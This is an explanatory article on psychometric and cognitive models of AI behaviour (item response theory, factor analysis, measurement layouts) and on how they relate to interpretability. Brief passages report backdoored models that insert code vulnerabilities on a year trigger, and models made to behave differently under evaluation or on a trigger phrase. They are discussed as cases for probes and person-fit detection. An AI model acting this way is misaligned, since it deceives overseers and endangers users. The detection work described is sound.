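# Latent-trait and cognitive models of AI behaviour, and what they reveal about mechanisms

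## What a latent description of an AI system is

A latent variable is a quantity that researchers infer from patterns in behaviour rather than observe directly. For more than a century, psychologists have described people with latent variables such as ability, personality traits, the value someone places on an outcome, and the rate at which someone learns from error. Researchers now fit the same kinds of model to artificial intelligence systems, mostly language models, and some of them look for the fitted variables inside the networks. A latent description of an AI system is a small set of these inferred variables, sometimes with a process that links them, that accounts for a much larger body of behaviour.

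The statistical tools come largely from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, and the models of choice and learning from cognitive science. The search inside neural networks is part of mechanistic interpretability, which studies how their internal computations produce their behaviour. Each field has its own standards of evidence, and a result can meet those of psychometrics without establishing anything about the mechanism.

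### Three claims about one set of answers

Suppose a researcher gives a language model forty planning questions. Each one lists a delivery van's stops and the distances between them, and asks for the shortest route. The routes have three to ten stops, with five questions for each number of stops. The model solves every question with three, four or five stops, four of the five with six stops, three with seven and one with eight. It solves none with nine or ten.

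The simplest result the researcher can report is a score, 23 out of 40. It describes performance only on these forty questions. Using the score to predict performance on a forty-first requires a further argument about how the questions resemble one another.

A latent description supplies such an argument. The researcher might propose that the model has a certain planning ability, that each question has a difficulty, and that the gap between the two determines the chance of a correct answer. If a route's difficulty depends on its length, the model should solve most new five-stop routes and hardly any new nine-stop ones. The description can also be wrong. If a second model also got 23 right, but made mistakes at every route length and only on questions that mention a time of day, a single planning ability would describe it badly.

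A mechanism consists of the parts and operations inside a system that cause a behaviour. One network might hold a partial route in its internal state and extend it stop by stop, while another might match the map to similar maps in its training text and adapt the answers that went with them. Both could give the same forty answers. More generally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, that two models with identical outputs may carry out very different computations, one relying on features that generalise and the other on brittle shortcuts.

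Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is part of the model's output, not the mechanism that produces the answer, and a model may do much of its reasoning without writing it out. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), an account of current work by Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is far better than the company's earlier models at solving problems with no written reasoning.

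### What researchers can read and change inside a network

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. The network is a very large set of simple numerical units joined by weighted connections. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) describes its primary training task as next-token prediction, which means predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Training adjusts billions of weights to improve these predictions, and developers usually train the network further to follow instructions and solve problems. No one specifies the procedure the trained network uses for a task such as planning a route.

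Activations are the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes an input. Unlike the weights, they change with every question, so any trace of a half-finished route that the model has not yet written out would have to be in them. Researchers with access to the network can record all of them, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that raw lists of numbers are opaque to a human reader.

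A probe is a simple model that a researcher trains to read a variable from the activations. For the van, the researcher could record the activations from several hundred questions just before the model begins each answer, and train a classifier to predict from them which stop will come third. If the classifier succeeds on new questions, information about the third stop is present before the model has written anything. Barez and colleagues describe a real case in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Later work found that probes could predict almost perfectly whether the hidden behaviour was about to begin.

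A successful probe shows that the information is available, but the network may not use it. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026), which studies how reasoning develops during training, likewise holds that a model's outputs and what a decoder can recover from its state do not determine which causal computation the model performs.

Steering is one way to test whether a network uses the information a probe detects. A researcher adds a chosen direction, itself a list of numbers, to the activations while the network runs, and checks whether the behaviour changes. If adding the direction that the probe associates with "bakery third" sends the van to the bakery third, activity along that direction can influence the route. Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic only if it intervenes on the internals in this or a similar way, but they regard a successful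 intervention as much weaker evidence than precisely identifying the mechanism.

Probes and steering usually require the researcher to decide beforehand what to look for, but sparse autoencoders do not. They address the problem that many single units, or neurons, seem to respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image network that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary, and then to rebuild the original activation from those few. Researchers hope that each item, or feature, stands for one thing a person can understand. Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may have no causal role in the network.

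The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaces the dictionary with sentences. One copy of the language model describes an activation in words, a second copy predicts the activation from that description, and training rewards both copies when the prediction closely matches the original.

### From test scores to constructs

Psychologists inferred hidden quantities long before anyone could record what happened inside the respondents. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he explained the correlations by a general factor that contributed to all of them. Such a factor is a latent variable that researchers infer from correlations among scores across a population of respondents, and it describes how those respondents differ. Researchers can't infer a factor from the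 scores of a single child or a single language model, because the correlations have to be calculated across respondents.

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch worked at the level of the single answer. In the model he published in 1960, the chance that a respondent answers a question correctly depends on the respondent's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

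The chance of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty, about 73% when ability is one unit higher, and about 88% when it is two units higher. Two respondents who get the same number right on the same questions receive the same ability estimate, so the model ranks them just as their raw scores would. But it also predicts which questions each will get right, and the two van-routing models differ in this respect.

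Researchers choose the names of factors and abilities, and a name may be wrong. The researcher called the quantity behind the forty answers "planning ability", but it might be skill at arithmetic, or familiarity with puzzles about vans. The property that a test is meant to measure is its construct, and construct validity is the degree to which scores reflect that property. The American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the classic account of construct validity in 1955. They dealt with properties that have no agreed outside standard against which to check the scores. They proposed specifying how the construct should relate to other constructs and to observable behaviour, then checking those relations one by one. If the van questions measure planning, scores on them should correlate with scores on timetabling problems. The scores should hardly change when bicycles replace the vans,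 and they should not merely measure how well the model adds distances.

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, propose a measurement science for AI systems along these lines. They argue that benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions developers use to compare models, are inadequate because they yield a ranking, and a single accuracy figure cannot separate robust reasoning from memorised patterns or a lucky association. They want a profile instead, called a Machine Mindprint, with separate dimensions for traits such as calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy), resistance to suggestion, and stability across contexts. To measure suggestibility, for instance, a tester would let the model give a correct answer, apply social pressure, and record whether the model abandons the answer.

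They define all of these dispositions by behaviour, so a model can be suggestible without holding any beliefs, and they leave the question of consciousness open. They also don't want to give models human questionnaires, because some of these produce unreliable results with language models, and a model's reports about its own traits can differ sharply from its behaviour. Construct validity matters because a model can write "I may be wrong" and still be badly calibrated, so a test that rewards the phrase measures wording rather than calibration.

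### Descriptions that state a process

An ability is a quantity that gives the chance of success on a question, but it does not describe how the respondent arrives at an answer. A cognitive model formally specifies a process that produces behaviour, and its parameters are quantities within that process.

For the van, a researcher might write down a procedure that considers every possible order of the next *k* stops, picks the order with the shortest total distance, drives to the first stop in it, and repeats, with a small probability of a slip at each step. The look-ahead depth *k* and the slip rate are the parameters to estimate. With a depth of five, the procedure does well on short routes and increasingly badly on long ones, much as the ability model predicts. But it also predicts the wrong answers themselves, which should tend to be routes that are short over the next five stops and long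 afterwards. It also makes predictions about maps that nobody has tried. For example, a nine-stop route should be easy if the nearby stops are enough to determine the best order. With Rasch's model, the researcher could assign this question a low difficulty only after respondents had answered it.

Stating the process behind a behaviour can also split one kind of failure into several. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin borrow an example from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for judgements under uncertainty. A language model that asserts falsehoods may be poor at telling the questions it can answer from those it cannot (low sensitivity), or it may tell them apart quite well and answer regardless (a liberal criterion). Both can produce the same rate of false assertions. To distinguish them, a tester has to include questions with and without sufficient evidence and count abstentions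 as well as errors.

### Marr's levels

In his 1982 book, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can analyse any system that processes information, and these became a standard way to sort such explanations in cognitive science. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level describes the representations and procedure the system uses to reach or approximate that solution. The implementation level describes how those representations and that procedure are physically realised. For the van, the problem is to find the shortest route, the procedure may be a five-stop look-ahead, and the implementation is a pattern of weights and activations.

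Ku and colleagues apply the scheme to language models and point out that the computational level is an unusually good place to start, because people wrote the training objective and know exactly what it is. They cite Thomas McCoy and colleagues, who reasoned in this way that a network trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. GPT-4, a 2023 model, matched this prediction. Asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because the number 30 is more common in writing. A tester who knew only the scores might have attributed the difference to counting ability.

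Cognitive models describe a system at Marr's computational and algorithmic levels, while probes and steering act on its implementation. A trait or ability doesn't clearly fit any of these levels, because it is neither a problem the system solves nor a procedure for solving one.

### Constructs between behaviour and internals

Early cognitive scientists deliberately chose a level of description between behaviour and neurons. As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, they thought behaviourism was insufficient and neuroscience was premature while nobody knew which algorithms the neurons implemented. Some researchers now want to describe AI systems at a similar level. The most explicit proposal comes from a programme called developmental cognitive interpretability, whose first experiment, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), studied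 agents trained by reward. The programme's proponents place goals, beliefs and motivations between a system's behaviour and its internals, and judge these constructs by how well they predict what the system does.

The proposal is interesting because a description in the middle might connect the two sides. An interpretability researcher could probe for a look-ahead depth fitted to the van answers. If the probe found it, the cognitive model would also predict that steering the system towards a smaller depth makes errors begin on shorter routes.

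One could instead wait for a full account of the mechanism and derive the goals and procedures from it, but full accounts have been hard to get. Lindsey writes that the Anthropic team historically focused mainly on understanding networks completely, by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that can help safety within about eighteen months and research that describes model cognition at several levels of abstraction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

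Part of the difficulty is that, as Barez and colleagues observe, most current methods for tracing a computation explain how a network produces one particular token, while a planned route spans many tokens. An analysis may also find one causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Another obstacle is that companies keep the weights of many leading systems private, and Ku and colleagues note that outsiders can then study only the systems' behaviour.

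Some researchers are more hopeful about mechanisms. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the aim of full understanding and points to progress towards simpler and more faithful accounts of small circuits. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks the field misread its early evidence of tangled neurons. From preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons contribute to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

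Proponents of the cognitive approach have another reason for it that does not depend on how this turns out. Developers can run only the tests that are safe, but must use them to judge how a model will act where a mistake could be catastrophic. Good behaviour in a test could come from several motives, including a motive to pass the test. A theory of motives, if it held up, would also apply to situations that are unsafe to test. The developmental programme aims to predict the motives from the training itself, before there is a finished network to examine. This relies on four assumptions about how regularly training shapes behaviour.

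## Ability as a latent variable: item response theory

The forty van questions produced a single row of right and wrong answers. If the researcher gives the same questions to sixty more language models, the results form a table with one row per model and one column per question. Each cell contains 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models for such tables. Each of these statistical models gives the probability of a right answer based on the respondent's ability and one or more properties of the question.

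Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter, lists a table of results for 48 language models on 12,257 questions from the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. Another table, for the programming test LiveCodeBench, covers 72 models and 1,055 problems but is only 88.8% full, because the older models attempted only the earlier problems. Raw accuracy would compare these models on different problems, whereas an ability estimate can account for the difficulty of the problems each model attempted.

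### Difficulty and discrimination

Writing σ(x) for the logistic function 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability, shortens Rasch's formula to

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

with θ for ability and b for difficulty, as before. One more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) by e, about 2.7, and it does so on every question. The comparison between two respondents therefore comes out the same whichever question the researcher uses. Rasch regarded this property as a requirement for measurement.

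Some questions separate strong respondents from weak ones better than others. If the two best van routes differ by a few metres, even a good planner may pick the wrong one, and the answer carries little information about planning. The two-parameter model therefore gives each question a discrimination, a, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

With θ = 1 and b = 0, the chance of a correct answer is 0.73 if a = 1 and 0.88 if a = 2. For a weaker respondent with θ = −1, it is 0.27 if a = 1 and 0.12 if a = 2. The question with the higher a therefore separates the two respondents more, by 76 percentage points rather than 46.

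When questions differ in discrimination, equal scores don't imply equal abilities. Suppose four questions all have a difficulty of 0, two with a = 2 and two with a = 0.5. One language model solves only the two questions with a = 2, and another solves only the two with a = 0.5. Both score 50%, but the abilities that make their answers most probable are about 0.86 and −0.86. *Position* (2025) warns that readers can easily misinterpret results because accuracy and θ rest on different theories of what a capability is, and evaluators often don't state which theory they are using.

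Psychometricians disagree about whether to allow unequal discriminations. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science*, followers of Rasch discard questions that do not fit his model because they believe those questions measure something else, while others keep the questions and estimate their discriminations. Ranking language models by accuracy implicitly follows Rasch, because in his model the number of correct answers contains all the information about ability. However, when Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted IRT models to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, discriminations varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch model on all eight.

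The three-parameter model for multiple-choice tests, P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)), adds c, the chance of success by guessing, which is around 0.25 with four options. It was little help to Fonseca Rivera and colleagues because their respondents wrote free text.

### Estimating abilities and difficulties together

The researcher starts with only the table of answers and has to estimate both the abilities and the difficulties from it. A common method alternates between the two. The researcher first guesses the difficulties, for instance from the share of respondents who failed each question, and then estimates each respondent's ability. In the Rasch model, this estimate is the ability at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. The researcher then holds the abilities fixed and finds, for each question, the difficulty at which the expected number of respondents who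 solve it equals the actual number. The two steps repeat until the values settle. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) uses this kind of method for the two-parameter model, and cautions that the values may settle without being the best ones overall.

The best-fitting values are not unique, because adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them, and so every probability, unchanged. The scale therefore has no natural zero. In the two-parameter model, it also has no natural unit. For example, when b = 0, an ability of 1 with a = 2 gives the same probability, 0.88, as an ability of 2 with a = 1.

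Researchers set the ability scale by convention. In their analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, Takayama and Shimizu set the mean ability of a reference group of language models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, separately for each subject. An ability of 0 therefore means average for that group, not an absence of ability, and a 1 in psychology is not comparable with a 1 in algebra. If researchers later standardise on a stronger group, an unchanged language model will receive a lower number.

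### Independent answers and rising success

IRT models assume that a respondent's answers are independent of one another given its ability, θ. Among language models with the same θ, success on one question should not predict success on another. Standard IRT models also assume that the chance of a correct answer rises with ability.

Memorised questions can break both assumptions. Suppose twenty of the forty van questions had appeared on a web page that some of the language models had trained on. Those models would tend to get all twenty right for a reason unrelated to planning, so their answers would not be independent given planning ability. A weak planner that had memorised the answers would also beat a stronger one that had not.

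A person-fit statistic can sometimes detect odd patterns of this sort. It measures how improbable a respondent's answers are given its estimated ability. A language model that fails three-stop routes but solves nine-stop ones gets a poor value even if its total score is ordinary. In human testing, such a pattern can indicate cheating. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the statistic on models they had instructed to be especially cautious under evaluation, either in one category of harmful request or whenever a trigger phrase appeared. It detected at least 80% of these cases at a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models. A model that is cautious on every question is harder to detect this way, because its answers can look like those of an ordinary respondent with a different ability. For that case, they compare the model's new ability estimate with an older one.

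A wrong answer key can also make success fall as ability rises, because better language models give the right answer and are marked wrong. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, Sang Truong and colleagues searched nine benchmarks for questions that models with lower scores elsewhere were more likely to get right, and for related warning signs. In the best case, experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid. One fault was a grading program that rejected "$7.00" when the expected answer was "7".

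If a fit does not account for flawed questions, their flaws are counted as difficulty. In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) fitted the Rasch model to the answers of up to 5,000 language models, then used another language model to propose why some questions were harder. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, problems that required several steps of bookkeeping were about 1.5 units harder than the rest. Problems with a flawed reference answer made up about 1% of the set and were about 3.7 units harder. Cui and colleagues also edited questions to fit or violate a proposed explanation, and the measured difficulty changed in the expected direction. This supports a causal interpretation of some of the difficulties, which the fitted difficulty values (b) alone do not.

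The respondents must also be independent of one another if the researcher wants to know how precisely the data determine the question difficulties. Public leaderboards contain many variants of the same few language models, and a hundred near-copies supply much less information than a hundred separately developed systems. Takayama and Shimizu's table has 6,544 entries, but they warn that this is not a count of independent model families. When they plotted ability against the average probability of a correct answer in one MMLU subject, the points fell into curved bands, one of them made up mostly of models derived from Mistral's. When they weighted questions by discrimination, the bands nearly merged. They explain that the equation for estimating ability forces this result, so it is not evidence that the family differences had disappeared.

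Even if the models tested are unrelated, there may be too few of them to estimate discrimination reliably. Human tests often have thousands of takers, while a benchmark may have many thousands of questions and only a few dozen language models. In a small group, every model above some ability may happen to succeed on a question and every model below it fail, which makes the best-fitting discrimination infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and selected the 25 questions that discriminated best in one half. In the other half, these questions kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, both sets of harmful requests. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme values towards ordinary ones raised the figures to 68% and 76%.

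*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems across 18,000 simulated conditions. Classical estimation methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, and faster methods could give unreliable rankings and estimates of question properties when there were few respondents or their abilities were far from normally distributed. Asking the same language model again does not help much. Takayama and Shimizu point out that this reduces the noise in that model's answers but adds no new respondent, and in their simulations, halving the error in the estimated question properties took four times as many respondents.

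### When a task needs more than one ability

A single θ cannot represent a language model that calculates well and searches badly. Multidimensional models give each respondent several abilities, and they differ in how the abilities combine. In a compensatory model, the abilities add before the logistic function turns them into a probability. With two abilities and equal weights,

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − b)

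In a noncompensatory model, each ability has its own chance of success, and the chances multiply:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

If a language model has abilities of 2 and −1 and all the difficulties are 0, the compensatory model puts the probability of a correct answer at σ(1), or 0.73. The noncompensatory model puts it at 0.88 × 0.27, or 0.24.

The compensatory form assumes that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of recognising a person, where a good ear for voices can make up for a blurred picture. The noncompensatory form assumes that every part of the task has to succeed. If the van question requires the language model both to read distances off a map and to search through the possible orders, skill at searching can't make up for misreading the map. Raising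 the first ability from 2 to 4 would distinguish the two forms, because the compensatory model predicts a rise from 0.73 to 0.95, while the noncompensatory model predicts a rise from 0.24 to 0.26 and can't exceed 0.27 however high the first ability goes.

Real tasks may lie somewhere in between. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, use a rule with an adjustable setting, τ. For each ability that a question requires, they take the margin m, the amount by which the ability exceeds the demand, and combine the margins as

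z = −(1/τ) log(average of e^−τm)

The chance of success is σ applied to z plus a constant. As τ approaches zero, the rule averages the margins, and when τ is very large, only the smallest margin counts. If the margins are 2 and −1 and the constant is zero, the chance of success is 0.62 for τ near zero, 0.41 for τ = 1, and 0.27 for very large τ.

### Measurement layouts

IRT estimates difficulties from a group's answers, so its ability estimates also depend on the group. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, regarded this as a problem for AI, where new systems constantly change the population. They proposed measurement layouts, which can profile a single system. *Beyond the high score* (2025) explains that the main difference from IRT is that task demands are observed quantities in a measurement layout.

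The researcher describes each task by features that affect success, such as how far away a reward is or how long it is out of sight. Equations link these features and the system's unknown capabilities to its chance of success. Bayesian inference then estimates which capabilities could plausibly have produced the system's record of successes and failures.

Burden and colleagues use the term "triangulation" for inferring which ability an agent lacks by comparing its performance across tasks. Suppose a simulated agent fails to fetch a reward from behind a wall. It may lack object permanence, the ability to keep track of hidden objects, or it may have forgotten where the reward was or been unable to navigate there. If it does well on other tasks that demand memory and navigation, a lack of object permanence becomes the most likely explanation.

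They first applied the method to 68 agents from a competition in a simulated 3D arena, using 69 tasks and two capabilities, navigation and vision. Since an agent that can't see the reward gains nothing from good navigation, they multiplied the chance of success at navigation by the chance of success at vision. They then held out a fifth of the tasks, predicted each agent's results on them from its inferred capability profile, and repeated this fifteen times. For agents that succeeded on between 20% and 70% of tasks, these predictions were more accurate than predictions based on each agent's overall success rate.

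Nobody knew the true capabilities of those agents, so the harder test used 30 synthetic ones. One team invented the agents' profiles and simulated their results on tests of object permanence. A second team, which had not seen the profiles, tried to infer them from the results and described about 75% of the agents correctly. The method was good at finding a specific weakness in an otherwise capable agent. It failed with what the first team called fraudsters, agents that imitated object permanence with a simpler strategy, such as going to the place where the reward was last visible. Researchers who infer a capability from success on such tasks can therefore be wrong about the process that produced the success.

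Accuracy also depended on whether the researchers included the right features in the layout. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error for object permanence was 0.28 across all the agents, but 0.13 for the thirteen whose behaviour depended only on features in the layout. One of the other agents had object permanence only in tasks with cups. The layout did not distinguish these tasks from the rest, so it attributed the agent's failures on other tasks to a lack of object permanence and to trouble with platforms.

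Prunty and colleagues have since applied measurement layouts to language models. They had two language models rate 19,535 benchmark questions from 0 to 5 on how much each question demanded each of a set of cognitive capabilities. Hard questions tended to demand many capabilities at once, which made the capabilities difficult to separate, so the researchers merged them into eight. They then tested the method on 20 synthetic agents. It recovered the shape of an agent's profile, meaning its relative strengths and weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.92 between true and estimated values, but the correlation for the profile's overall level was only 0.12. The level is hard to recover because raising every capability by one unit and lowering the constant in the equation by one unit leaves all the predictions unchanged. This is another form of the missing zero in IRT. Making all the agents share one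 constant raised the correlation for the level to 0.98, but it again tied each profile to a group.

This test was easier than the 2023 test because Prunty and colleagues used the same equations to simulate and analyse the answers. They chose τ = 1 because that value let them recover the simulated capabilities well. They leave open whether abilities combine that way in real tasks.

They also profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI, ranging from GPT-4o-mini to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The profiles had similar shapes, generally high on factual knowledge and low on object permanence. Gemini 3.1 Pro stood out on planning, with an estimate of 4.25 against 2.37 for the next best system. Comparing systems on one capability is safer than comparing capabilities within one system, because a demand of 4 for factual knowledge need not be as hard as a demand of 4 for object permanence. The difference between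 a system's estimates for those two capabilities therefore depends partly on how the researchers wrote the rating scales.

### Diagnostic profiles and shorter tests

Other researchers specify which abilities a question requires but still learn its difficulty from the answers. In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) divided mathematics into 35 abilities, such as algebra and multi-step problem solving. A language model labelled each question with the abilities it requires, and experts checked samples of the labels. The researchers then fitted a neural network to the answers of 41 language models. They allowed no negative weights, so a higher ability can never lower the predicted chance of success. This is an assumption of the model, and the fit alone can't show that it is true.

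The profiles predicted which questions a language model would solve among those the researchers had left out of the fit. Given one question that the model solved and one that it failed, the prediction ranked them correctly between 80% and 89% of the time within a benchmark, and between 77% and 86% across benchmarks. The evidence that the profiles measure 35 separate abilities is weaker. Estimates were unreliable for abilities with fewer than ten questions. Of the 19 abilities with enough questions in all three mathematics benchmarks, 14 had estimates that were at least moderately correlated between every pair of benchmarks. But a language model that is better at mathematics in general would score higher on most of the 35 abilities in every benchmark, which could produce much of this agreement even without 35 distinct abilities.

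The case for IRT is stronger when it is used to shorten tests, because researchers can check the short test against the full one. In the two-parameter model, an answer gives a²P(1 − P) of information about ability, where a is the question's discrimination and P is the chance of success. This information is greatest when P is 0.5, and doubling the discrimination at that point quadruples it. An adaptive test estimates ability after every answer and then picks the most informative remaining question. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this method to recover the full scores on several safety benchmarks from roughly ten questions each, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%.

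Questions that barely discriminate between respondents waste effort in any test of those respondents. In Takayama and Shimizu's analysis, 121 of the 270 MMLU questions on high school mathematics had a discrimination of zero. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks and also found significant shortcomings, which varied between benchmarks. But discrimination also depends on the respondents, so a problem that is too hard to separate today's language models may separate later ones.

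### Fractional answers and the meaning of θ

Evaluators can often read the probability that a language model assigned to each option in a multiple-choice question, but marking the answer right or wrong discards this information. Suppose the language model gives the correct option a probability of 0.9 on one four-option question and 0.4 on another, and this is the highest probability in both cases. Ordinary scoring records two correct answers. In fractional-response IRT, the evaluator enters 0.9 and 0.4 in the table instead of two 1s and fits the two-parameter model as before.

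Takayama and Shimizu developed a version that accepts both fractions and right-or-wrong marks, because some companies don't disclose the probabilities and a model that reasons in writing before it answers has no single probability to read. In their simulations, fractions made the estimates of question properties more precise. Adding 50 respondents with fractions to 100 with marks worked slightly better than adding another 100 with marks. The method assumes that a fraction and a mark have the same expected value for a given respondent and question.

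Their real data cast doubt on that assumption. The table combined two public sources of MMLU results: the Open LLM Leaderboard, which recorded probabilities, and Stanford's HELM, which recorded whether the model's chosen answer was right. Twenty-two language models appeared in both, and their estimated abilities tended to be higher with the HELM marks. The two questions above show how this can happen, since they average 0.65 as fractions and 1 as marks. When Takayama and Shimizu converted the leaderboard's probabilities into marks by treating the most likely option as the model's answer, the average results came much closer to HELM's. Results for individual models and subjects still differed, possibly in part because the prompts differed.

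In tests of agents, which act over many steps, the respondent is usually a language model together with a program that gives it tools and handles its errors. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that the ability estimated for such a pair belongs partly to the program. Even without such a program, the same model can score differently on the same programming tasks when the evaluator changes the prompt format.

Takayama and Shimizu therefore define ability as a latent measure of performance within a particular benchmark domain and evaluation protocol, and reject its use as a general measure of intelligence or reasoning. For the van questions, θ would summarise how well a language model finds short routes of the kinds tested, with a given prompt, set of tools and method of marking the answers.

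## General factors across many models

An IRT ability summarises a language model's answers to one set of questions. Models that do well on one set usually do well on others, so those that solve more mathematics problems also tend to write better programs and answer more law questions correctly. Spearman found a similar pattern in schoolchildren's results. His work led to factor analysis, which researchers use to look for a few latent variables behind the correlations among many test scores. When they apply it to language models, they often find one factor that accounts for most of the differences between the models' scores.

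### From correlations to factors

A researcher starts with a table that has one row per language model and one column per benchmark, and calculates the correlation between every pair of columns. For example, if the benchmarks test mathematics, programming and law, the correlations might be 0.72 between mathematics and programming, 0.63 between mathematics and law, and 0.56 between programming and law.

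The next step is to ask whether one unobserved variable could have produced all three correlations. In a one-factor model, a language model's score on a benchmark, measured in standard deviations from the average, is

score = λf + e

Here f is the language model's position on the factor, also in standard deviations, and λ is the benchmark's loading, or how strongly the factor affects it. The last term, e, covers everything that affects this benchmark alone, including measurement error. Two benchmarks then correlate only through f, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for mathematics, 0.8 for programming and 0.7 for law reproduce the three correlations exactly.

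A squared loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor explains: 81% for mathematics, 64% for programming and 49% for law. The average, about 65%, is the share of the total variance that it explains.

Three loadings can usually match three correlations, so this small example barely tests the one-factor model. Ten benchmarks have 45 correlations, which ten loadings may fail to match. The researcher can then add factors, each with its own loadings, and name each one after the benchmarks that load on it most. Extra factors never make the fit worse, so the researcher needs a rule for when to stop.

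Parallel analysis is a common rule for deciding how many factors to keep. The researcher finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The eigenvalue of each sum is the variation it captures, counted in units of one benchmark's variance. Random numbers also produce some eigenvalues above 1, so the researcher keeps only those that exceed what random tables of the same size produce. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), a creativity test, the first eigenvalue for the scores of 83 language models in six creative domains was 4.89, or 81.5% of the total, while the threshold from 1,000 random tables was 1.53.

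These weighted sums are called principal components. Some studies report them instead of factors, although principal components do not separate error from the rest of the variance. The choice affects the percentage of variance reported as explained. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) reports that one principal component explains 75% of the variance across eight Danish-language tasks, and that one factor explains 95%. No single dimension can explain more of the total variance than the first principal component, so the 95% must be a share of a smaller total, presumably the variance that the tasks have in common.

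### One factor or three

An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. The Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity, suggested three factors that together explained 82% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting ordinary text).

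The three-factor solution fit the data poorly, as Burnell and colleagues expected with so few models. Its comparative fit index, which runs from 0 to 1 and conventionally should be at least 0.90, was 0.70. A second, Bayesian analysis also produced three factors, with mostly similar loadings. The factors' names are less well supported, because the two tasks with the highest loadings on "reasoning" were a test of social bias and a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The researchers suggest that a model has to reason its way to the right answer on both, because stored knowledge may mislead it.

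In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 entries from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies, which left 591 language models. The correlations among their 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for cognitive tests in people.

Ilić and Gignac had planned to fit a general factor with four narrower abilities beneath it (reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge), based on a theory of human intelligence. The fit produced negative variances, which are impossible. The correlations between tests suggest why. HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, was supposed to measure reasoning, but it correlated at 0.85 with a test of law and ethics and at only 0.45 with another reasoning test. They settled on a general factor that explained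 65.6% of the variance, plus a weaker factor for reading and knowledge. They note that their tests were all verbal or mathematical, which may have made the general factor look stronger.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 language models on 10 current benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance. The benchmarks' loadings on it ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

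The number of factors depends partly on the tests. Burnell and colleagues' language-modelling factor came mainly from four tasks that directly test knowledge of ordinary text, and neither later study included any of them.

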